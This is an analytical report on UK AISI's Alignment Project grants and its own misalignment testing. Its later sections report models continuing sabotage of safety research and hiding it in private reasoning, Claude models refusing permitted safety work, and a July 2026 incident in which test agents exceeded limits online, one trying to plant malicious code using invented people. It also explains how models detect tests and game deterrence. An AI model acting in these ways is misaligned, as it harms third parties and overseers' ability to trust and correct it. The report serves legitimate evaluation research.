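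A sponsor probably learns more in these weeks than at any other point before the research starts, because the sponsor has to understand why the first experiment would fail in order to suggest a better one, and the applicant can argue back. Sponsors could also steer a project towards the needs of UK AISI's testers, for instance by asking for code that the testers could run themselves. The published rules neither required nor prohibited this.

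Sponsors then had to step back to avoid what UK AISI called advocacy bias. A separate panel assessed the full applications, and a selection board made the final decisions. The award announcement describes this stage as an assessment by expert reviewers and a moderation board. Keeping sponsors out of the decision is fairer to applicants, since a sponsor who has spent a month on a proposal will probably want it to win. But the sponsor may never hear the panel's best criticisms unless someone passes them on.

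### The first round in numbers

UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and funded 60 projects. Those projects are in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. UK AISI planned to notify applicants between 5 and 19 November 2025, and it announced the awards in February 2026, during the AI Impact Summit in India.

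At most 7.5% of applicants received a grant. The first step was the hardest. No more than about 13% of applicants reached the shortlist, and 59% of those won funding. UK AISI's own staff therefore judged nearly seven out of eight applicants on a short proposal alone. To do this well, the team needed considerable expertise before the programme started.

A lack of money probably caused part of the delay. In his November post, Irving put the shortfall at £13 million to £17 million and asked for new funders. By February UK AISI had raised another £12 million, slightly less than the low end of that range, which brought the total to £27 million.

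Sources describe that total differently. In February the government called the £27 million "available". According to a later version of the programme's home page, the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, the first round alone awarded "over £27 million" to "over 60 projects". If so, the first round used more or less all the money announced in February, leaving little for a second round, which did not open. The £30 million figure comes from Resolution, a research non-profit that Irving and other members of the Alignment Team later helped to found. It may be rounded, or it may include money that arrived after February.

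The mean grant across the 60 projects is £450,000 if the total is £27 million, or £500,000 if it is £30 million. But some of the total may be computing credits. If the £27 million includes the whole £5 million from AWS, the cash comes to £22 million, or about £367,000 per project. Some projects may have received close to the minimum of £50,000.

It is also hard to tell how much of the money is public. The announcements give the size of only two private contributions, £5.6 million from OpenAI and up to £5 million in credits from AWS. OpenAI's contribution is about 21% of the £27 million total. If the total includes all the AWS credits, the two companies together provided 39%, and the other £16.4 million or so came from British, Canadian and Australian public bodies, Anthropic, Microsoft, several philanthropies and some venture investors. The public share could therefore be well above or well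 below half.

The source of funding matters for assessment capacity because it affects the grant terms. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply*, grants that UK AISI or its parent department funds come with a standard, non-negotiable agreement. Other funders may set different conditions. UK AISI also recommended that projects it funded directly last 4 to 6 months, compared with 6 to 24 months for the programme in general. Shorter projects would give its staff results sooner but are less suited to hard theoretical problems.

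### Supervising the research

The project should begin with a kick-off meeting, ideally within two weeks of the parties signing the funding agreement. The funder pays monthly in arrears, provided the recipient reports on agreed milestones. UK AISI told applicants to expect monthly calls with their research sponsor in a typical project, though the amount of supervision depends on the project's length and value. Sponsors may arrange other meetings to discuss findings, but the rules do not require visits to the laboratory.

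Monthly calls could let UK AISI learn about results early, including some that are never published. Suppose a team builds a test for deception and finds that models detect the test in half the scenarios. The paper may come out a year later and describe only the scenarios that worked. A sponsor who hears about the failed scenarios on a call can warn UK AISI's test designers not to repeat them.

This benefit lasts only if the sponsor shares what they learn. The milestone reports outlast the calls because a successor can read them. But the reports are also part of how researchers get paid, so researchers have some reason to present their work as on track and mention false starts only in conversation. An institute that wanted to keep this knowledge would have its sponsors write up the false starts for the testing teams.

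Under the agreement, recipients own the intellectual property in their results but grant the Alignment Project a free, worldwide licence to use it, which the Project can pass on to others. If UK AISI can exercise that right, it could adapt a grant holder's software for its own tests or give it to a contractor. Publication is less certain, because UK AISI told applicants that any restrictions on publication would depend on the funder and the project, and that commercial investors might have their own concerns about sensitive information.

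Selection and supervision also take staff time. Reading 800 short proposals at 20 minutes each would take about 270 hours. Spending ten hours on each of the 101 shortlisted applicants would add about 1,000, and a one-hour monthly call with each of 60 grant holders would add 720 over a year. These times per task are guesses, but they add up to about 2,000 hours, a little more than one person's working year. That seems a reasonable amount of time for such a wide view of the field. But well over half of these estimated hours come before the first grant starts, so staff who leave before the results arrive could take much of what they learned with them.

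The programme's public descriptions mostly cover what researchers will learn from UK AISI. The government promised grant holders "ongoing academic mentorship" from the institute's scientists, and the home page offers an expert to discuss ideas with throughout a project. The publicity did not make it a goal for the institute to learn from the researchers, though mentors often learn from the people they advise and probably will in a good project.

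Ministers, funders and advisers too talked about progress in the field or trust in AI when they spoke in support of the programme. At the launch, Irving argued that alignment research was not advancing fast enough compared with AI itself. He was describing a shortage of research, which grants can address even if government testers learn nothing from them.

At the end of a project, the recipient submits a report on its results, with an impact assessment if the funder requires one, and the Alignment Project team judges whether the project achieved what it promised. These checks do not measure what UK AISI's staff have learned, so a project can pass them all even if its sponsor is the only official who understands it. UK AISI could measure this in simple ways, such as counting the funded methods that its testers have tried, or checking whether a second member of staff could repeat a grant holder's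 experiment without help.

The record so far is mostly about selection. Irving's post and the award announcement are good evidence that the staff read the proposals and worked with the shortlisted teams. Irving also reported in November 2025 that UK AISI had held an alignment conference in London for newcomers and people experienced in the field, so its staff were meeting specialists outside the grant process too. The only public evidence for monthly calls, milestone reports and early sight of results is the rules, which show only what was supposed to happen. It is also early, since a 24-month project that began after the February announcement will not finish until 2028.

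### Would the grants bring recruits?

Grants could also help UK AISI find people to hire, but the terms do little to encourage this. Grants can pay doctoral students for work on a project, but are not meant to fund a full four-year doctorate. They also can't cover training, because UK AISI expects teams to already have the skills they need. The UK government's official grant listing, *The Alignment Project*, welcomed researchers who had never considered alignment before, so the programme may draw established mathematicians and economists into the field. But most of them have jobs they like, and a grant of several hundred thousand pounds gives them another reason to stay in those jobs rather than join UK AISI.

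Hiring a project leader before the research ends could also disrupt the project. The funding agreement is with the university, and the funders terminate it if the leader moves to another university. UK AISI's rules do not cover a move to the institute, but that would presumably cause a similar problem. The best time to recruit would be near the end of a grant, when the institute knows the researcher's work and the money is running out.

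Contact with outside researchers can also draw staff out of government. Resolution's founders include researchers from UK AISI's Alignment Team and from Timaeus, another alignment non-profit, and they cite their experience of working together as one of their main reasons for joining forces. They do not attribute this to the grants, but a sponsor who spends months with excellent outside researchers may decide to work with them full-time.

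### Two other UK AISI grant schemes

Before the Alignment Project, UK AISI had already funded outside research through its Systemic Safety Grants, which support research on protecting the services and infrastructure where people use AI, such as hospitals and financial markets. It received more than 300 applications and awarded 20 grants of up to £200,000 each, or at most £4 million in total. At most 6.7% of applications succeeded, a slightly lower rate than the Alignment Project's.

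The two schemes differ most in who read the applications. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience*, two parts of UKRI led the review of the systemic safety applications. More than 150 external reviewers produced a shortlist of 82, an expert panel assessed the shortlist, and UK AISI made the final choice. This saves staff time and brings in more expertise than one institute has, which suits a scheme covering subjects from telecoms to the courts. But if UK AISI's staff saw only the shortlist, they missed about three-quarters of the applications and most of the chance to survey the field. The Alignment Project's approach is better for building assessment capacity.

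The Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, was more closely connected to testing. It offered between £50,000 and £200,000 for research on AI security and safety, including cyber-attacks and other misuse. The UK AI Security Institute told applicants in *Grants* that their work could be used in "real world model testing" and support technical advice on policy. Proposals had to fit the institute's remit. Shortlisted applicants typically spent two weeks with a research sponsor, and grant holders had to attend regular progress meetings.

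On paper, the Challenge Fund should produce more relevant results per pound than the Alignment Project. In practice it may not, and many of the tests would concern misuse rather than misalignment. The Alignment Project gives sponsors more time with each applicant and pays for larger studies of misalignment. UK AISI could have combined the two approaches by adding the Challenge Fund's link with testing to the Alignment Project's criteria for some grants. Reserving a fifth of the grants for research that its testers had requested would have left plenty of room for theory.

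### Company money and the independence of the assessor

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft help fund the Alignment Project, and UK AISI may have to judge the safety of their models. A company could favour research that suits its own methods, or avoid research likely to expose their faults. UK AISI might then learn most about the kinds of failure developers are happy to discuss. It might also hesitate to criticise a company whose money it wants for the next round.

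In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI says that its $7.5 million (£5.6 million) grant to the Alignment Project does not influence the selection process and only increases the number of "already-vetted" projects that the fund can support. Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit, helps administer the money. OpenAI also argues that independent researchers should explore ideas that do not fit any one company's plans.

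The timing supports OpenAI's claim. The company announced its contribution in February 2026, but UK AISI's staff had read the applications and identified the promising ones by the previous November. At the mean of £450,000 per project, OpenAI's money would pay for about 12 projects. Without it, the Alignment Project would probably have made fewer grants, and the remaining projects would not obviously have been more independent.

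The published rules, however, allow funders to influence selection. Each funder may review and score applications by its own criteria, and UK AISI warned applicants that some might do so. OpenAI says it did not affect the process, which may well be true, but the rules would have let it choose among shortlisted proposals. Outsiders cannot check this from the award announcement, which does not match projects to funders. OpenAI's argument about timing does not apply to Anthropic, which was a backer from the start. That is not evidence that Anthropic interfered, since it could have left the choice to UK AISI.

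The UK AI Security Institute asked its seven advisers to guide the programme's direction and research focus. One of them, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, also sat on OpenAI's board, as Transformer reported at the launch. Another, Sydney Levine, worked at Google DeepMind. AI companies could therefore have influenced the programme before OpenAI funded it, although advisers have no vote on individual grants under the published process.

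A third adviser, Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, a non-profit that won one of the 60 grants. This is a more direct conflict than a company's general interest in the field. It may have had no effect, since Bengio is one of the world's best-known AI researchers and LawZero could easily have won on merit. UK AISI told applicants that it would consider conflicts of interest from the first stage onwards, but did not explain what people with conflicts would have to do. The rules do not list the selection board's members, and they provide for independence from the research sponsors but not from funders or advisers.

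UK AISI relies on company money only to a limited extent, because its parent government department pays for the institute itself. If OpenAI withdrew, the grant programme would shrink, but the institute's testers would keep their jobs. The institute relies more on developers for access to their models, which the companies gave voluntarily when it began. A company that wanted to pressure the institute would probably get further by restricting that access than by withholding research funding.

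Grant-funded research also has some protection that a private test lacks, because the teams work in many institutions and other scientists can challenge what they publish. The greater risk is in the research that nobody funds, because it produces no papers for others to criticise. UK AISI could address much of the concern by publishing who sat on the selection board, who recused themselves from which decisions, and which funder paid for each project.

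## What the funded research is about and how much of it helps assessors

In *Our priority research areas*, UK AISI asked for projects that develop "mitigations to safety and security risks from misaligned AI systems". A mitigation changes how people build, train or use a model. An assessor usually cannot change the model, and needs to find out whether it is misaligned or whether the developer's mitigation worked. The two aims overlap because researchers who develop a mitigation also have to measure its effect.

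UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* has eleven areas, arranged roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical. The first five are information theory and cryptography, computational complexity theory, economics and game theory, probabilistic methods, and learning theory. The next five are reinforcement learning (training by reward), cognitive science, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), benchmark design, and methods for training a finished model further and drawing out its full abilities. The last is AI control, which is about constraining models that may be misaligned.

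Two of these areas are close to an assessor's work. UK AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* covers tests of behaviour that people cannot easily oversee, including tests of models that may be trying to deceive them. *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* covers models that exploit their reward, hide abilities during training, or behave differently once in use. Researchers could propose work outside the eleven areas, so the agenda is only a rough guide to what UK AISI funded.

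### Sorting ten of the projects

Public announcements describe ten of the 60 projects in enough detail to sort them by their use to an assessor. The UK AI Security Institute described three when it announced the awards. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes four funded by CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation. The ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, Germany, announced one, and Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two.

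The projects fall into three groups according to their main planned result. The first group contains tools or methods that an assessor could apply to an existing model as soon as they are ready. The second contains projects that would help an official judge a claim in a developer's safety case but would not provide a test. The third contains work that would mainly help developers, or that might help assessors in the long run. This grouping is a judgment based on short project descriptions, not UK AISI's own classification.

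| Group | Project | Planned work |
|---|---|---|
| Usable on an existing model | ELLIS Institute | Measure and reduce models' awareness of tests |
| Usable on an existing model | Jiang (Alberta) | Estimate very small failure rates |
| Helps judge a safety case | Kong (Alberta) | Find out whether corrective training is a trustworthy safeguard |
| Helps judge a safety case | Van Roy (Stanford) | Model mathematically how training produces dangerous misalignment |
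| Helps judge a safety case | Jin (Toronto) | Use game theory to give guarantees about groups of AI agents |
| Developers or long run | LawZero | Build an AI system that is safe by design |
| Developers or long run | Bergemann (Yale), Morris (MIT) and colleagues | Design incentives and rules for AI systems |
| Developers or long run | Silverstein and Ganguli (Stanford) | Make the outcome of training more predictable |
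| Developers or long run | Duchi, Johari and Van Roy (Stanford) | Find out what data agents need to reflect honest human preferences |
| Developers or long run | Kahn (Toronto) | Use simulated physics data to study how models learn |

The three groups contain two, three and five projects, but three of the placements were doubtful. Jin's guarantees could support a safety case, but she also plans tools to help developers and policymakers keep control of AI agents, and that work might belong in the third group. Bergemann and Morris also have policymakers in mind, but their work is more about setting rules than checking a model. Jiang's statistical tools already exist in other fields, but if adapting them to language models takes longer than expected, they would belong in the second group for now. Depending on these decisions, between four and six of the ten projects would help assessors fairly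 directly.

That is better than one would expect from the selection criteria, but ten projects are weak evidence about the other 50. Even if the ten were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the number in the first group would run from 2 to 31 of the 60, and they are not random, because institutions choose which grants to publicise. The three projects that UK AISI chose to illustrate the range of its portfolio all fall in the third group.

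### Measuring whether a model recognises a test

The ELLIS Institute has the clearest assessment project of the ten. Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping will study evaluation awareness there for two years, with funding from UK AISI's parent department for five full-time researchers (ELLIS Institute, 2026). UK AISI recommended only four to six months for projects it funded directly, so it seems to have made an exception for a problem that its own testers also face. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) wrote that evaluation awareness made it less clear whether their results were valid.

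The ELLIS team plans to release benchmarks, methods for probing a model, recipes for training "model organisms", and code for steering a model. An assessor could combine these tools.

The simplest way to check whether a model can tell tests from real use is a benchmark. The assessor collects transcripts of both and asks the model which are which. A poor score is only mildly reassuring, because the model might recognise a test without saying so.

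Researchers can use a probe to look for signs inside the model that it recognizes a test. As the model reads a text, it produces numbers that researchers can record as a vector, h. They collect these vectors from known tests and known real use, then fit weights, w, and a constant, b, so that the score w·h + b is high for tests and low for real use. The assessor can then calculate the score for a new transcript.

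A high score does not show that recognising the test changed the model's behaviour, and Anthropic's figures for Mythos 5.2 did not show this either. Steering could help to find out. The assessor runs the same scenarios again while subtracting some of the "test" signal, so that h becomes h − αw, where α sets how much is subtracted. If the model sabotages its task in 2 of 1,000 ordinary runs and in 30 of 1,000 steered runs, the difference is a first estimate of how much misbehaviour the model's awareness was suppressing.

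The change might also have confused the model. To check, the assessor can shift h by the same amount in a random direction. If sabotage rises just as much, the assessor can't conclude anything about awareness from the original result.

Researchers can also check steering on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw, such as misbehaving only when they see no sign of a test. If steering fails to expose the planted flaw, an assessor should not trust it on a frontier model. Success is weaker evidence, because a planted flaw may be easier to expose than one that arose in ordinary training.

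Probing and steering require access to the model's internal states, which UK AISI would have to get from the developer, while the benchmark requires only the model's answers. Open release would let any government use these tools for free, but developers could also train their models on the published tests, deliberately or by accident. UK AISI's staff would therefore probably have to use the ELLIS methods to build private versions of the tests.

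### Failures too rare for ordinary tests

Bei Jiang's project addresses a different weakness of clean test results. If a model fails with probability p on each run, the probability of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5% when p ≈ 3/n. So an official who sees 3,000 clean runs can be fairly confident only that the model fails less than once in 1,000 runs. To rule out a rate above one in a million with the same confidence, the tester would need about 3 million clean runs. A model that failed once in a million runs and was used 100 million times a day would still fail about 100 times a day.

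Other fields, such as engineering and insurance, have to estimate the chance of events they have rarely seen. Jiang plans to apply their methods to language models. Brooks and Amii (2026), the Alberta research institute where Jiang is a fellow, describe this aim but don't name particular methods. Two standard ones show how it might work.

The first method breaks a rare failure into steps. To sabotage a task without being caught, a model might have to notice an opportunity, act on it, and then hide what it did. If each step has a 1 in 100 chance of happening once the previous one has happened, the whole sequence has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. A tester who waited for complete failures would need millions of runs, but could instead save the transcripts in which the model noticed the opportunity and restart the model from those points many times. A few thousand runs might then be enough to estimate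 the probability of each step, and multiplying the three probabilities gives the overall rate.

The second method, importance sampling, tests the model on inputs that are likely to cause failure, then corrects for how rare they are in ordinary use. If such inputs make up 1 in 10,000 real requests and the model fails on 1 in 100 of them, they add one failure per million requests to the overall rate.

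Both methods require the tester to have some idea how the failure will happen. They suit jailbreaks, in which a user tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards, because testers know many of the tricks. A model that waits for a signal nobody has thought of could pass every intermediate step without warning. Jiang's work may therefore help with misuse at least as much as with deliberate deception. Its results could also arrive sooner than those from ELLIS, since CIFAR is giving each of its four projects $165,000 for one year, with a possible second year.

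### Whether training removes the problem

A developer that finds misbehaviour will often train the model to stop, test it again, and report that the problem has gone. Linglong Kong's project is about when an official should believe such a report. Brooks describes a statistical framework to establish whether corrective training can be "a trustworthy safety mechanism" or whether developers need more fundamental safeguards. Kong will study online fine-tuning, in which the developer keeps adjusting a model as new examples of bad behaviour come in. He wants methods that need few examples, and the project's title refers to "resistant behaviors", those that are hard to train away.

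Training and testing on too few examples can miss rare misbehaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves only in response to a trigger that appears in 1 of every 10,000 conversations. If a developer corrects the model on 1,000 conversations and tests it on another 1,000, the probability that none of the 2,000 contains the trigger is 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 82%. If none does, the training leaves the behaviour unchanged and the test doesn't detect it. The developer would need about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of encountering the trigger at least once, and correcting the behaviour once might not be enough to remove it.

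Training can also backfire if the model learns to recognise the situations in which developers correct it. The model would then stop misbehaving in tests but continue elsewhere. If Kong found how many corrections a given kind of behaviour needs, an official could ask for more evidence from a developer that had made fewer. The official would still have no new test to run, so the project belongs in the second group.

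Benjamin Van Roy's project looks at an earlier stage, with a planned general mathematical model of how training can produce a misaligned system that poses a catastrophic risk. This is difficult because two goals that lead to the same action in every training situation earn the same reward, so the reward alone cannot determine which one the model learns. A useful theory would describe what makes a model more or less likely to learn a harmful goal. An official could then examine Anthropic's claim that severe, unknown and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely by looking at how the company trained the model, as well as at how the model behaved in tests.

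Both projects would add to a thin literature. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a critique of how AI developers use safety cases, gives an illustrative list of research on safety cases for alignment by UK AISI, AI companies and others. According to the paper, none of the listed work had gone through formal peer review, probably because the field moves so quickly. Academics on grants have more reason than company staff to submit their work to a journal, though peer review would add to the delay.

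### Work for developers and for the long run

Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli want to make the result of training easier to predict. Training uses an optimiser, a procedure that adjusts a model's weights to reduce its errors. An ordinary optimiser is a little like a ball that rolls into a valley and slows through friction until it stops. There are a huge number of valleys, and nobody can predict where the ball will end up. Energy Conserving Descent, which Silverstein developed with G. Bruno De Luca, removes the friction, so the ball keeps its total energy and keeps moving. The method is designed so that the time the ball spends in each region follows a known probability distribution.

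A textbook example from physics shows how that is possible, although Energy Conserving Descent uses different equations of motion. Let θ be the ball's position, with one coordinate for each of the model's d weights. Let V(θ) be the height of the landscape, which represents the model's error, and E the total energy. If the ball eventually explores every region it has the energy to reach, the probability of finding it near θ is proportional to

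(E − V(θ))^((d − 2)/2)

With ten weights, the exponent is 4. The ball is then 2⁴ = 16 times as likely to be at a place where E − V is twice as large. It therefore spends most of its time where the error is low. Researchers can calculate this without following the ball's path.

However, the ball may not explore everything. In the attention blocks of a transformer, the design behind most language models, rotating two sets of weights by the same amount leaves the output unchanged. In frictionless motion, a symmetry like this creates a conserved quantity, like a planet's angular momentum in orbit, and that keeps the ball out of some regions. This is probably why the project's title mentions "symmetry breaking". Silverstein and Ganguli will test whether changing the attention blocks makes training faster and better, and whether they can steer training towards complex, aligned solutions and away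 from simpler, misaligned ones.

An official cannot apply any of this to a finished model. If developers adopted the method, they might one day cite the distribution in a safety case as evidence of what training was likely to produce. An assessor would then need to ask whether the optimiser really had explored the loss landscape. But first the method has to work at a meaningful scale, and then a developer has to prefer it to the optimisers it already uses.

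LawZero's project is also about how to build an AI system. In its "Scientist AI", one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and they communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. To reduce the risk of deception, LawZero trains the checker to have minimal agency, meaning little tendency to pursue goals of its own. It also plans a system for tracking where web data came from and how far to trust it. The checker could eventually help officials examine other models, but LawZero would first have to show that it was reliable.

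Yonatan Kahn's simulated physics data would let researchers check whether a model has learned the true structure behind the data, because they know what that structure is. That may improve the science of how models learn, but much more work would be needed before it could help an official make a decision about a frontier model.

### Does theory help an assessor?

Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist at Boston University who advises the Alignment Project, argues for provable guarantees of alignment. In an endorsement UK AISI published on the programme's website, she says they suit cases "where your solution must be robust to optimization pressure". Training pushes a model towards whatever earns a reward, including loopholes that nobody has noticed, and a finite set of tests can miss them.

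Theory can help assessors even though nobody is close to proving that a frontier model is aligned. To prove that a safety method works, researchers have to state the conditions under which it works, so an official who understands the proof knows which conditions to check. The agenda's section on *Computational Complexity Theory* covers when methods for supervising powerful AI lead to good outcomes, when they are provably impossible, and how large their errors can be, all of which an official would also want to know about a developer's method.

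In debate, for example, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge, human or AI, picks the winner. The hope is that lying is harder than exposing a lie, so honesty becomes the winning strategy. But researchers found that a dishonest debater can hide a flaw in a very long argument, and the honest debater may know the conclusion is wrong but be unable to find the flaw. If a developer reports that its judge picked the right answer in 95% of debates, an official who knows about this weakness would ask how many of those debates involved arguments that long. If none did, the 95% would be of little use for judging the method on hard problems.

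Economics can help in the same way. UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* invites work on the incentives of AI agents that act strategically. Part of Bergemann and Morris's project concerns "memory design", the choice of what an AI system remembers or forgets. To see why memory matters, suppose that a model remembers nothing from earlier sessions, and that 99 of every 100 opportunities to cheat are tests. The model gains G by cheating in a real situation and loses L by cheating in a test. On average, cheating pays only if

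G/100 > 99L/100, or G > 99L

The protection is this strong only if the model cannot tell tests from real situations. A model that recognises half of the tests, and behaves well in those, faces only 49.5 unrecognised tests for each real opportunity, so cheating is worthwhile once G exceeds 49.5L. If it recognises every test, the protection disappears. The calculation also assumes that the model cares about the penalty. An official who understood the calculation would ask for evidence on both points before accepting an argument based on deterrence. The ELLIS team is trying to measure whether models can tell tests from real situations, so the theory also helps to show which tests are worth building.

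Critics of theoretical grants can argue that the results will arrive too late and be too far removed from what testers do. The second objection seems more serious. When OpenAI announced its donation, it acknowledged that independent researchers often struggle to do work that needs frontier models and large amounts of computing power. A theorist can study a simplified model without either, but the results may not apply to the systems people use. UK AISI's Alignment Team warned that researchers who cannot tell which problems matter most tend to choose those that are theoretically appealing or easy to study. It proposed starting from sketches of safety cases, which show the claims a developer would have to establish and where evidence is missing. Grants chosen this way could fund highly theoretical research that still helps answer a question officials will face.

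The evidence on delay is mixed. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, a paper with Alignment Project funding, appeared in September 2026, about seven months after UK AISI announced the awards. Alignment midtraining teaches a model about the behaviour its developers want, at a stage between its initial training on huge amounts of text and its later training as an assistant. Stress-testing the method could help an official decide how much weight to give the method in a safety case. The paper cites an OpenAI post from March and an Anthropic post from May, so the researchers were keeping up with company work published since the awards.

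The grant may not fully explain this speed. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropy, also funded the paper, and some of the work may have begun before the award. The researchers also used AI to generate ideas and run experiments under their supervision. If many grant holders use AI this way, results could come sooner than is usual in academia, though AI can speed up the developers' work too.

Some theoretical results can also be useful even if they arrive late. The weakness in debate will still exist in 2028, and officials will need to know about it if developers still use debate then.

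## Who did the work in the government's own misalignment assessments

UK AISI published its first misalignment test results in November 2025, three months before it announced the Alignment Project grants. It tested newer models in April 2026, and in July it had to investigate what its own test agents had done on the live internet. In September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had attacked targets outside the limits of a simulated test. The public record shows fairly clearly who did the work in these four cases, though it contains less about the last two.

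### The teams involved

UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff, some of whom held senior posts at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Several teams work on problems related to misalignment. The Alignment Team works on theory and reviewed the grant applications. The Red Team attacks models' safeguards and tests how models behave. A Control Red Team looks for weaknesses in the monitors that AI companies use to watch their own models. The Control team studies how to use a model safely even if it is misaligned, and released ControlArena, a software library for such experiments.

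Model Transparency, another of the teams, published a report in May 2026 on whether AI systems will become harder to oversee. This matters to the testers because some of their best evidence comes from a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. They would lose that evidence if models stopped writing readable reasoning.

UK AISI puts a team's name on many of its blog posts. Between November 2025 and September 2026 it published five posts about whether models sabotage, cheat or otherwise act against their users' intentions, and all five carry the Red Team's name. None of the posts on the institute's blog carries the Alignment Team's name, though that team may still have been active, since some posts have no team name and it also publishes elsewhere. The team names suggest that the people who chose the grants and the people who tested the models were mostly in different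 teams.

### Would a model sabotage safety research?

AI companies use their own models in research, including safety research. A misaligned model could do that work badly on purpose, for example by weakening a safeguard in its successor. Souly and colleagues tested for this in OpenAI's GPT-5 and three of Anthropic's Claude models: Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and an early, pre-release version of Opus 4.5.

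The team started from Petri, a free tool from Anthropic in which one AI model, the evaluator, tests another, the target. The evaluator simulates the user and the results of any commands the target runs. The team found that Petri's scenarios were often unrealistic. The evaluator gave the target suspiciously convenient tools or returned results that looked fake. To fix this, the team studied the requests that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, sends to the company's servers, and built an imitation with the same kinds of tools.

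The team built each scenario from four choices: the purpose of the research, the method, whether the research would change the target itself or another model, and whether the target worked alone or with a user. In one scenario, the target might have to produce training data that makes a model less inclined to preserve itself. By changing one choice at a time, the team could see what affected the target's behaviour.

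The team also checked whether the scenarios looked real. They summarised tasks from records of their colleagues' ordinary work with Claude Code and ran the same tasks through the imitation. They then showed models a real record and an imitation and asked which came from a test. The best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers used the sabotage scenarios instead, the models could usually pick out the test. The imitation was good, but the sabotage tasks were recognisable as tests because few users ask a programming assistant to change another model's values.

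Only a team with its own engineers and records of everyday use could have run this check so easily. The researchers also learned things that an outsider might not think to ask about. The evaluator, which they had told to look for misalignment, sometimes turned a harmless task into a worrying one. For example, a project to improve a model's mathematics became one to make it solve pupils' homework instead of teaching them, and some target models refused to help.

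An AI grader flagged a small share of the runs as sabotage. Staff reviewed a sample of these and judged them all to be false alarms, mostly cases where the model being tested had a good reason for doing less than its best. Souly and colleagues therefore reported no sabotage by any of the four models. They acknowledged that the grader was hard to tune because they had no confirmed case of sabotage to tune it on. Nobody knows how many real cases it would miss. The model organisms that the ELLIS Institute plans to build with its grant could help, since a model built to commit sabotage would supply the missing examples.

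How much of a model's reasoning the testers could see depended on the developer. Anthropic gave them its models' full chain of thought, but OpenAI did not share GPT-5's. With reasoning switched on, the early version of Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 17.1% of cases, compared with 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but this means little because the testers couldn't read its reasoning.

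Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often refused to do the safety research at all. Outside the tests, Sonnet 4.5 also declined to format text for a UK AISI researcher because the text described this study's scenarios and the research involved deception.

### The second round

By April 2026, UK AISI had a larger set of 297 scenarios. According to its *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, it used them to test pre-release versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, as well as Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. It again found no model that began to sabotage research on its own. The two newest models almost never refused to help.

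If the testers had run each of the 297 scenarios once, finding no sabotage would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a sabotage rate above about 1% in scenarios like these. It would be much weaker evidence about real use, because all four models could reliably tell the scenarios from real work when asked.

Because there was little sabotage to study, the testers added a second test. They used another model to write the start of a sabotage attempt, cut it off at some point, and gave it to the model being tested as if it were that model's own earlier work. A well-behaved model should notice the problem and correct it. Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none.

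Mythos Preview also hid what it was doing more often. Its private reasoning contradicted its messages to the user in 65% of the continued attempts where the earlier work included reasoning about sabotage, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. UK AISI did not know why.

These percentages don't estimate how often a model would sabotage research at Anthropic, because a model there would rarely start with a sabotage attempt already under way. UK AISI pointed out that this could happen if one model took over another's work. The test is more useful for comparing models, and it showed a difference between two recent models that the first test had not shown.

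Robert Kirk, Alexandra Souly, Abby D'Cruz and Xander Davies were authors of both the first report and the full report on this second round, so the institute's main published work on misalignment testing depended heavily on these four people. The fifth author in April was Kai Fronsdal, who was also first author of the paper that introduced Petri, the team's main tool. UK AISI's author list doesn't give employers, so he may have been a new member of staff or an outside collaborator.

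Anthropic made seven of the eight models tested in the two rounds. It also supplied the original tool, Petri, as well as early access and the models' reasoning, and its Sonnet 4.5 acted as the evaluator in the first round. This made the work possible, but it also means that the government's test could share some of the blind spots of Anthropic's own. If Petri tends to produce certain types of scenarios, two clean results from tests based on it are weaker evidence than two from unrelated tests.

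### The July 2026 incident

The third case began as a capability test. In late July 2026 UK AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where testers measure how well a model can attack computers. The testers had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which block dangerous requests, and had given the agents internet access so they could download tools.

According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, some agents used that access to act against real people and organisations. The testers ran seven models 122 times in total and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of those runs.

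| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. UK AISI found no evidence that any of the actions caused real harm.

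Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. The true uncertainty is therefore larger than the 95% confidence interval for Mythos 5 of about 11% to 35%, which assumes independence. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort, so their number is weak evidence of how often different agents would decide to misbehave.

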